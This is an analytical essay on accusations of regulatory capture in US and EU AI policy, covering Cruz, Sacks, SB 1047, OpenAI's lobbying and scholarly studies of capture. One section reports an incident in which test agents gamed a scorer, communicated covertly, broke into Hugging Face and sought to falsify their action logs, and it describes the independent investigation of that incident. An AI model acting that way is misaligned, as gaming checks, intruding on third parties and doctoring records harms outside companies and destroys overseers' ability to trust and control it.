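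On 31 July, the committee accepted two amendments to the bill that established the AI Safety Institute. One, from Cruz, barred agencies from saying that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should assess its effects on different groups. The other was meant to keep people linked to Big Tech out of AI policymaking, as Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reported. Members who feared censorship or the revolving door could therefore vote for specific protections against them and still keep the testing of dangerous models.

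Together, the charges let listeners dismiss a warning by pointing to who was behind it. If OpenAI said that its models might become dangerous, the charge was that it wanted to shut out rivals. A RAND researcher who said the same had a billionaire's money behind her, a federal official was a censor or had once worked for a lab, and a British academic was a foreign influence. By the end of 2024, Cruz had raised an objection to nearly everyone who knew how to test a model, but none of the objections concerned what the tests would find. His letter to RAND asked who had worked on the order, who had paid them and which federal grants RAND had received, but not whether reports on safety tests would help the government prevent an attack.

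### Effects on Republican legislators and voters

Cruz's amendment to rescind Biden's order failed in committee by 14 votes to 12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). The vote is the clearest sign of a common Republican position, though a senator who cared only about executive overreach would have voted the same way.

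Cruz had much less success against other AI legislation. Before the meeting, he had filed an amendment to replace Young's bill with a ten-year moratorium on regulations like those in Biden's order, but Axios reported that the amendment had no co-sponsors. On the day he attacked regulatory capture, the committee approved ten AI bills with bipartisan support, according to Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) page lists Young's and Thune's bills as passing by voice vote, which does not record who objected. Another AI bill, the CREATE AI Act, passed 19 to 7. The committee had only 14 members on the Democratic side, so at least five Republicans voted for it.

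Thune's bill would have required companies to assess the risks of their most critical systems. He celebrated its committee passage the same afternoon and called for "basic rules of the road", according to his office's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024). A year later, resistance from both parties defeated Cruz's attempt to override state AI laws through the Republican budget bill, according to the left-leaning site Common Dreams.

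There is little evidence about voters' views. In an Ipsos poll from the fall of 2023, more than 70 percent of Republicans supported many parts of Biden's order, such as standards and tests to make AI systems safe, but only 39 percent favored making it easier for highly skilled immigrants to come. TIME reported that in a late June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75 percent of Republicans, and the same share of Democrats, preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The wording probably raised support, since few people would say they oppose being careful. Both polls came before the platform and Cruz's main statements, so they show that the party's leaders were not following a demand from their voters, but not whether the leaders later changed voters' minds. AI was not a top concern for voters in 2024.

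The charge of elitism later spread beyond its first targets. The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* describes a quarrel among conservatives over how fast to develop AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, named Musk and Sacks as the accelerationists' connection to the White House. A critic in the same article dismissed part of their coalition as "the opportunistic tech community".

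## How AI safety advocates answered the charge

Warnings about the danger of AI began decades before the frontier labs existed, which counts against the charge that the labs made up the danger to win protective rules. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who like Turing had no AI company to protect from competitors, wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

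According to Scott Alexander, author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, effective altruists and an overlapping online community called the rationalists were concentrating on the risk of a runaway superintelligent AI by 2010. OpenAI began five years later and Anthropic eleven. Alexander used this history to dispute the capture charge after the labs called for a slowdown in 2026. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he argues that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

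Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10 percent or higher. These estimates are guesses about something nobody has observed, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Still, the results make it hard to argue that only people with a product to sell are alarmed.

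So the labs did not invent the fear. This weakens the accusation by Cruz and Sacks that the labs manufactured or inflated it. It does much less to weaken Vance's argument, because he called the concern legitimate and objected to what companies were doing with it, and a company can exploit a fear that other people had first.

### Quarrels with the labs

On 17 September 2024, four days after Cruz wrote to RAND, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four people with inside experience of AI companies. Helen Toner, a member of the OpenAI board that fired Altman, said that companies often called regulation premature because the science of AI safety was too young (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). She took this as an admission that they did not know how to prevent massive harm, while profit and competition drove their decisions. She asked for transparency rules, outside audits, whistleblower protections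 and clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm.

William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, testified that for long periods its security was so weak that he or hundreds of other employees could have stolen its most advanced models. Neither witness's testimony seems to have benefited OpenAI.

Whether safety advocates supported liability is a good test of their sincerity, because one of their accusers proposed it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) complains that Amodei's essay on slowing AI, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asked for audits but left out product liability. The column argues that Anthropic could easily afford audits, while liability would cost it real money. Toner had asked for both two years earlier. Advocates also put liability in SB 1047, which would have let California's attorney general sue developers. The investment firm Andreessen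 Horowitz (2024) listed this new liability among its objections to the bill.

Even a proposal from the labs' critics might not hurt them, though. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No frontier lab did so, but a pause at GPT-4's level would have kept rivals from overtaking OpenAI. Saunders praised parts of a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which also included licensing, the kind of rule most likely to keep newcomers out.

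Advocates have attacked even Anthropic, the lab closest to them. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wrote that the terms were not good, and that he would now reject such a compromise even if they were.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and fears that the technology could kill everyone, answered the All-In hosts' attack on Anthropic and its supposed allies point by point in 2025. The hosts suggested that Anthropic timed its warnings to its fundraising. Mowshowitz replied that the company had just finished raising money, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had lately been playing down the risk of extinction in public. The hosts blamed the movement for the image generator that drew a black George Washington,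 and he answered that Google alone was responsible. When they called it sinister that Anthropic had hired Biden's officials, he pointed out that it employed Republicans as well. He also objected that they used "doomer" both for people who fear for jobs and for people who fear extinction, two groups that mostly don't overlap. He also quoted Sacks, who in 2024 had called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, "a potential successor species".

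Mowshowitz convincingly separates people whom the hosts had lumped together, but he is less convincing about motives, since he accused the hosts of bad faith while objecting to the same accusation against his own side. He admitted that Anthropic's lobbying partly served Anthropic, and he reported that many people who share his fears think the company has sold out. He also said that Anthropic did not want a pause and that a pause would damage or destroy the company. That answer looks weaker now, because in September 2026 Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together.

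The accusers reply that the labs and the advocates share money and staff. *Follow the Power*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, reports that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, recommended more than $4 million in 2025 for three AI policy groups. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, advised Elon Musk's lab xAI. However, Astral Codex Ten says he gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest.

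The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. It complained that people from groups he funds had helped spread a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. An investor who cared only about his stake would be unlikely to fund that. According to Townhall, Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public, and its filing would list backlash against AI as a risk to the business. Alexander thinks such a corporate plot would be "incredibly dumb". But a donor can have influence without directing anyone, by funding groups that already agree with him.

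### Exemptions for small developers

The advocates' most concrete answer was that the rules they backed did not apply to startups. Wiener (2024) wrote that SB 1047 applied to "only large labs, not startups" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to the two investors leading the campaign against the bill. The bill covered a model only if training it took at least 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

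Wiener wrote that he had added the $100 million test partly to protect startups, and that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. He told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". The investors called the bill a moat for the market leaders, but Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it at that point.

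Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that the exemption was "largely meaningless" because even young AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. As evidence, the firm said that several of its startups had raised well over that sum, but this does not show that they spent that much on training a single model.

The firm also claimed that at least three existing models, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4, already exceeded one of the bill's limits, 3×10^25 operations. That limit applied only to the computing power used to fine-tune, or further train, a model the bill already covered, and the companies had trained these three models from scratch. Wiener said that no publicly released model had yet reached the 10^26 operations that would have brought it under the bill.

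The firm had a stronger argument about the future. From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change the threshold, and the firm objected in its letter that the bill set no limits on how. It cited export controls from the 1990s on "supercomputers" that would cover today's smartphones. Wiener's second test, a cost of $100 million, would exclude smartphones, and as computing gets cheaper it could also exempt a startup that passed 10^26 operations. Wiener said the office could change only the compute limit, but the firm read the bill as letting it rewrite the whole definition of a covered model. If the firm was right, startups would have had to rely on officials' restraint. The legislature could have fixed this by putting a minimum into the law, so it was a reason to amend the bill rather than reject it.

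Townhall makes a weaker version of the objection. It warns that if Congress creates an approval process "keyed to model size", Anthropic will clear the threshold and startups will not. But a startup below the threshold would not need approval.

Not every advocate wanted high thresholds. When Sacks complained in 2025 that doomers had tried to ban models that were by then in ordinary use, Mowshowitz conceded that a very small number of people had, and said he and others had criticized them for it. The exemption is therefore a good defense of SB 1047, but not of everything advocates have proposed.

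### Whether motive matters

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, endorsed SB 1047. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio makes his case without relying on anything the labs say. He starts from the claim that nobody, including those who tell the public not to worry, knows how to make an AI smarter than people behave as its developers intend. Because the possible loss is enormous, he wants strong evidence of safety before anyone concludes that there is nothing to fear.

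Andreessen attacked this argument without mentioning who pays Bengio, asking what testable hypothesis believers in catastrophe could offer. Bengio admits that no reliable quantitative model exists and that expert surveys are not enough to settle policy, but he argues that this uncertainty is not a reason to wait, because laws and treaties take years to put in place.

In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that he had known some of the arguments for years but took them seriously only when he began to think about the future of his children and grandchild. That motive is admirable, but it doesn't show that he is right, since sincere people have predicted many disasters that never happened.

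Advocates do not always follow their own rule about motives. In the same essay, Bengio says that arguments for speeding up AI often come from very rich people and corporate lobbies with a financial interest. Hawley, a Republican, made the same point at the hearing with Toner and Saunders, saying that the executives who had promised the subcommittee a wonderful future "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". In 2024, then, critics cited AI companies' motives to accuse them both of exaggerating the danger and of hiding it.

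Hawley had a reason to raise the issue. When only a company's employees have seen a model, everyone else has to take their word for what it can do, and the employees' interests are a fair reason to doubt them. That doubt matters less once outsiders can check the claim.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Their task was to exploit flaws in certain programs, but Hugging Face was not one of the targets. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened.

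OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

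Like the program in Jack Clark's boat-racing story, the agents pursued a score in a way that nobody wanted, but they attacked a real company. The incident shows that Sacks was wrong to treat systems that escape their operators' control as science fiction, though it does not show that AI could end humanity. Amuse on X had fairly objected that Coxon offered a forecast and no evidence of wrongdoing, but METR described an incident that had already happened.

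OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report. It did not pay the investigators, but they accepted about $400,000 in free use of its models. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and the agents were often unreliable. The investigators also admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. Most of these limits would make a report too kind to OpenAI rather than too alarming.

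In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, Sacks said that after the attack it was "simply good business" for the labs to give up some power for reliability, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack would bring lawsuits. He did not call the attack a hoax, and his explanation works only if the danger is real, since otherwise customers and courts would have nothing to punish. He and the advocates disagree about whether those penalties are enough, especially for harms that no court could repair.

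He also wrote that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". But METR was investigating Anthropic's competitor, which commented on the report before publication and had a strong incentive to correct any exaggeration. The objection has more force against Amodei's plans for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes a system in which government agencies, or outside groups they license, would test new models, and the government could block a model's release or even its training. An evaluator with ties to Anthropic could then help keep a rival off the market, so legislators would need strict rules on evaluators' funding and staff. Still, Hot Air goes too far when it calls the AI safety industry "a creature of Amodei and his associates", because concern about AI safety is older than his company.

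Sacks told the labs to slow down without waiting for a law, and said that if they refused, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture. By the end of November, Amodei, who still wanted a law, had written that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

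## What research on regulatory capture in AI has found

Scholars who study corporate influence on AI policy mostly share the Republicans' suspicion of the companies, but many expect that influence to lead to weak rules or none. That outcome is closer to what Cruz, Sacks and Andreessen wanted than to what they warned about.

### The fear of weak rules

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with people who worked on AI policy in Congress, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation of general-purpose AI or none. One example was a law that put duties on businesses using a model while sparing the company that built it.

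Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. A think-tank executive said that AI developers weren't yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because their products weren't yet commercially successful. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry didn't matter when training a model cost a billion dollars.

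The executive's reason is out of date, because by 2025 Anthropic was selling its models to tens of thousands of startups. The economist's reason is better, because the cost of training would stop most newcomers before any regulator did. But it doesn't apply to companies that download an open-weight model and pay none of the original training cost, and Gurley thought those were the rivals the labs wanted to hold back.

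A former congressional staffer came closer to the accusers' view, suggesting that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid further compliance costs while their competitors have to catch up. Such a law would be a weak rule for OpenAI and a barrier to entry for a newcomer, combining two kinds of capture that people usually discuss as opposites.

The interviewees also disagreed about what regulation was for, naming 14 goals. That makes it hard to meet Carpenter and Moss's demand for a definite account of the public interest. Interviewees said companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute threshold. In California, supporters of SB 1047 said a high threshold protected startups. The same provision can look like capture to someone who wants more models covered and like a defense against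 capture to someone worried about small developers. Who is right depends partly on how dangerous the exempt models are.

Startups as well as large companies sought favors. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who joined the AI startup Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company from requirements in the European law.

The interviews are evidence of what informed people believed but can't establish what the companies did. Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through referrals. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so no interviewee represented those companies. They also showed interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers.

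Cruz would probably object that RAND produced the paper and paid for it with gifts from its supporters. The paper appeared a month after he wrote to RAND about its role in Biden's order. But the interviews took place months before his letter, and their main finding is unflattering to the AI companies he accused RAND of helping.

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it had. They also question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem self-serving, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as an example. They refer to a study of Boston by L. Adler, who argued that talk of regulatory capture had helped legitimize deregulating the city's ride-for-hire industry.

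### How companies shape the debate

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, meaning that companies persuade policymakers to focus on certain problems or to see regulation in a certain way. Interviewees said companies regularly told officials that the United States had to avoid regulation to win an AI race with China, that safety and innovation were in conflict, and that open-source AI drove economic growth.

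Cruz and Vance made similar arguments while accusing the companies of regulatory capture. If the interviewees were right, the senators were repeating part of the industry's message. That message could still be true, as could OpenAI's warnings despite the company's interest in regulation.

Advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews. Wei and colleagues cite a count by Cheng and Tanglis, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023 and that industry organizations had hired 85 percent of them. The count doesn't cover what the lobbyists asked for, but the paper provides some evidence on this. It reports that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules on general-purpose AI, and that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

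Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence policymakers. Universities often can't afford the computing power that research on large models requires, so academics depend on companies that can. One AI ethics researcher described being at a conference with a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence. When asked, a large percentage of them said they had been affiliated with DeepMind at some point.

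One interviewee said that industry can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit it, so a company can benefit without changing anyone's mind. Critics of the safety movement make a similar claim about Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. In both cases, the money may determine which sincere views policymakers hear most often.

Nine interviews dealt with information management, the selective release or withholding of facts. Examples included OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Both sides of the capture dispute have reason to worry about this channel, because officials who can't check a company's claims may believe it whether it exaggerates a danger or hides one.

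Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture, from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim". They counted 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles, most of which were published around the time of the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act or the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

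The most common patterns involved either influence over public discussion and knowledge, such as playing down risks or promoting a technology without evidence, or "elusion of law", which includes ignoring or misinterpreting laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labor. The most frequent argument used to justify capture was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

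Counting lawbreaking as capture stretches the term a long way. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may be acting illegally, but it hasn't changed copyright law or won over the people who enforce it. Birhane and colleagues reply in effect that repeated violations cast doubt on enforcement and may come to seem normal. That worry is reasonable, but showing that a company had captured the enforcers would require evidence about them.

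The choice of articles also affected the results. Researchers had shared 25 articles in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 came from a sample of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. The researchers may have tended to notice articles that matched their concerns, and Reuters may have missed a lot of lobbying because much of it happens in private.

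Applying the list also required judgement. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles they initially found no pattern in common. They then discussed their disagreements and left out anything they could not agree on. This probably removed some mistakes, but two other readers might have reached a different total.

A more basic limit of the study as a test of what Vance and Sacks claimed is that none of its 27 patterns specifically describes a company seeking strict rules to keep out rivals. A reader could have recorded such a request as lobbying, but the totals wouldn't distinguish it from a request for weaker rules. The words used to select Reuters headlines included OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Anthropic, the company Sacks accused most often. A story about Anthropic could still be included through a word such as "regulation" or "policy".

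One pattern on the list is a government adopting the industry's framing of an issue. Vance's Paris speech arguably fits, since he said that restricting AI now would paralyze a promising technology, though he meant the speech partly as a warning about capture.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or show that any of these patterns caused a regulatory outcome, but they urge policymakers to treat corporate capture as an emergency. Their evidence supports the more modest claim that reports on AI policy often describe companies resisting rules or trying to get around them.

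### Safety work as a substitute for law

Some scholars think the labs' talk of safety helps them avoid regulation, whereas Sacks argued that it leads to regulation. Companies present privacy technologies, measures against bias, safety evaluations and alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as intended) as answers to public concerns. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how these also serve as "mechanisms of legal influence".

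Federated learning, one of the technologies the research discusses, could help a company avoid regulation. It lets the company train a model on data that stays on people's phones. This can protect privacy, but the company might also argue that a law on collecting personal data doesn't apply because it never collected any. Similarly, a lab that publishes its own safety tests might persuade legislators that they don't need to require independent ones.

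Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that AI companies' voluntary promises were already setting the agenda for regulation and suggesting to officials that the companies had matters under control. They mentioned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company set its own conditions for developing more capable models, and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial. A safety test may catch a dangerous flaw even if the lab ran it partly to impress Congress.

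Yew and Judge both have posts at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches AI safety. Their paper therefore complicates the claim that safety researchers are the labs' allies. A person can believe advanced AI is dangerous and also think companies use safety language for their own purposes.

Sacks and these scholars interpret the same conduct in opposite ways, and a lab's own reports can't show who is right. The lab's position on a law that required the same tests and let outsiders check the results would be more informative. A lab trying to avoid oversight would oppose that law, while one trying to burden its rivals would support it and want it to cover small developers too.

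*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes executives from OpenAI and Hugging Face as offering Congress "industry-friendly interpretations of AI risks". But these companies' interests can differ. A restriction on open models would hurt Hugging Face, which hosts them, and might help OpenAI, so no single account of AI risk favors the whole industry.

Critics on the left generally conclude that governments need more power over AI companies. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" on AI regulation and a complete reversal of the federal government's position. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing an explicitly anti-capitalist AI policy with democratic control over the technology's infrastructure. That much control would also make a government more valuable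 to capture, a risk that worries free-market scholars.

### The case against a central regulator

Dickinson gives two reasons to expect large companies to shape any new law. The first, from the economist Mancur Olson, is that a favorable rule may be worth a lot of money to Google, which will pay lobbyists to obtain it, while each member of the public loses too little to organize against it. The second is that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technology and have to ask the industry for guidance.

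Both reasons are sound, but neither shows that the companies will ask for strict rules. Google may gain just as much from getting a rule dropped, and the public will be just as badly organized to defend it. Olson's argument therefore gives as much reason to expect corrosive capture as the kind Stigler described.

The people Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried about the lack of expertise. Wei and colleagues want governments and non-profits to build their own technical knowledge, with funding that doesn't come from industry. Dickinson would instead leave AI mainly to general laws on fraud, injury and contracts, because he thinks legislators can't learn enough about such a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it. METR's six days at OpenAI suggest that outsiders can learn a great deal about a lab's systems, although they needed the lab's cooperation.

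General laws, such as the law against fraud, have an advantage because AI companies didn't write them. But companies can still influence how courts apply these laws, and those with large legal budgets can survive lawsuits more easily. Relying on courts also means waiting for someone to suffer harm, which is the weakness of Andreessen Horowitz's proposal to regulate only how AI is used.

The R Street Institute applies Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists, who stoke fears of AI to win policies meant to prevent harm. This is milder than Andreessen's claim that many of them are bootleggers, and it leaves open whether their fears are justified.

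Ball makes a more useful case for the accusers because he takes the dangers seriously. He thinks society has a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse of the newest models, and that even well-designed rules on use would not be enough. But he considers a central government regulator a poor choice for reasons of "both practicality and political economy", and doubts that traditional regulation could adapt quickly enough.

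He proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on factors such as cost and technical standards, under government oversight. No single agency would decide who could build AI, and a company that disliked one body's rules could go to another.

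This would remove the danger that alarmed critics of licensing, because an uncertified developer could still release a model. But it could give incumbents a smaller advantage. If OpenAI could afford certification and a startup could not, only the startup would face lawsuits when its customers misused its model. Competition among certifiers might lower the price enough to prevent this.

Competition could also lower the standards. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which considers a similar system, warns that private regulators selling their services to AI companies may help them cheat on the government's goals. It also suggests that the government might find it easier to oversee five or ten regulators than a thousand companies, if it funds that oversight properly. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but it still depends on officials who can tell a good certifier from a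 lenient one, so it reduces the need for government expertise without removing it.

### Telling the two kinds of capture apart

Comparing companies' requests with successive drafts of a law would help show which kind of capture had occurred. If a lab's lobbyists asked legislators to delete a testing requirement that would have protected the public, and the next draft left it out, that would point to corrosive capture. If the lobbyists instead asked for the requirement to cover small developers who posed little danger, and the legislators agreed, that would look more like the kind Stigler described. Private requests would be better evidence than public statements because the two often differ.

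The purpose of some changes would remain unclear even with a full record. When legislators raise a compute threshold, they may be protecting startups or exempting large companies. To find out which, someone would have to list the models between the old and new thresholds, along with who made them and what they could do. If Google and Meta made most of them, protecting startups would have been a pretext.

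To measure a law's effects, a researcher could count how many new developers entered the market before and after it took effect, and compare their costs with those of the largest labs. She would also need to compare the results with those from a place without such a law, since investors might have stopped funding new developers for other reasons. That comparison would be hard to make for an American state's law, because a company in Texas that sells its model in California may have to follow California's rules.

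Neither Wei and colleagues nor Birhane and colleagues measured how an actual rule affected competition. There was little to measure in early 2024, when the interviews took place, because the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes an economic game between a company that creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance.

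This is relevant to the proposal to regulate the use of AI but not its development. In practice, many of the specialists would be startups that build on a large lab's model, so a law that exempted the lab could burden Little Tech and make its products less safe. But the result depends on the game's assumptions, and because the game has only one general-purpose developer, it can't show whether a safety standard would keep a second one out of the market.

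## What the frontier labs asked governments for

OpenAI was asking European officials for lighter rules eleven months before Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The accusers based their case on his Senate testimony. The European lobbying became public a month after that testimony, when TIME obtained the records.

### Lobbying in Brussels, 2022

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal placed its heaviest duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on systems classed as "high risk". The Commission invited comments and received 303. Businesses and business associations sent 52 percent of them, and academic and research institutions sent 6 percent, according to *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*.

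Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to trace what OpenAI wanted. In June 2022 three of its employees met Commission officials in Brussels and said they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper with more specific requests:

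- Systems such as GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, should not count as high risk in themselves.
- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could falsely pass for human work.
- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
- Some uses in hiring and education should be exempt, such as drafting a job description, or exam questions that a person would then check.

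The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment. It put a shorter list of duties on "foundation models", the large models that other products build on, and exempted systems that only assist a human decision. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that it supported the law's aims.

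This is the best-documented case of a lab trying to shape a law, because the lab's request can be compared with the next draft. It suggests corrosive capture, the weakening of rules, but doesn't quite prove it. Google and Microsoft were pressing for similar changes, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's paper mattered. The deleted amendment may also have been a bad one, since it is hard to see why using GPT-3 to write a human-looking birthday greeting should bring the same duties as using software to reject job applicants.

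The lobbying could still have hurt small companies. Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties belonged with whoever applied AI to a risky use, rather than with the often larger company that had built the general model. If a startup used GPT-3 to screen job applicants, the startup, not OpenAI, would have to provide the documentation and human oversight. A large lab can therefore shift compliance costs to smaller firms by asking for less regulation of itself. Andreessen Horowitz's proposal to regulate the use of AI rather than its development would divide these duties in much the same way.

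### Altman's testimony, May 2023

Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to Hendrix's rush transcript, he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capability. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana later asked each witness what he or she would do as king or queen for a day. Altman listed three measures:

- a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away
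- safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, for example to see whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers
- audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency.

Much of the push for licensing came from the senators. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which cannot be built without a license, and asked Altman whether he agreed. Altman said that OpenAI had been calling for this. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a critic of the industry, also agreed, and told Kennedy that he wanted a safety review like the FDA's. Graham was one of the strongest supporters of licensing at the hearing. Fourteen months later, his party promised to repeal an executive order that did not require licenses.

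When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what the law should cover, Altman said the easiest line to draw was a threshold for the computing power used in training, which the government could raise or lower as methods improved. He would exempt less capable models from licensing because "we don't wanna stop our open source community", individual researchers or new startups. He told another senator that "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google" and on the few other leaders. He also said the licenses were meant for much more powerful systems, which might take a long time to arrive, rather than for what models could do at the time.

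On these terms the rule would mainly have bound OpenAI and its largest competitors. But Altman preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which was much riskier for startups. He gave two examples: a model that could help create new biological agents, which is fairly specific, and a model that could "persuade, manipulate, influence" people's behavior or beliefs. An official could apply the second description to almost any good chatbot, including one from a company with ten employees. Altman said he was answering off the cuff and would rather send a considered list, so the example shows how loose the idea still was, not what OpenAI would have put in a bill.

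Within days, Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argued that licensing was easy for Altman to recommend because OpenAI was "already baked in as an incumbent" with billions of dollars behind it. The free-market group also feared that officials would use licenses to control speech, and asked whether a conservative search engine would get one for its chatbot. It criticized Graham in particular for offering the government a new way to censor after he had complained about censorship on social media.

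It argued that an exemption for small companies can discourage growth, because a startup with a better product has a reason to stay below the size at which duties begin. Most replies to the capture charge overlook this because they count only the firms a threshold exempts today. The effect should be small, though, when the threshold is far above what most startups will ever need and a company that reaches it can comply at little cost. Requiring a license that officials can refuse would discourage growth much more than requiring a report that a few employees can write.

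Marcus had given the same warning at the hearing. He called regulatory capture an obvious peril and described rules that do nothing but "keep out the little players", because only large companies can bear the burden of complying. He said this while supporting a licensing agency, right after Altman had warned about slowing startups down. The objection was therefore raised from the start, and both men treated it as a problem to solve in designing the rules.

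Large companies disagreed on licensing. If licensing was meant to protect incumbents, two of the biggest, IBM and Google, had not joined the effort. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, though she said some AI tools might need a license. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In comments to the Commerce Department the next month, Google also preferred to rely on existing regulators instead of a new department for AI.

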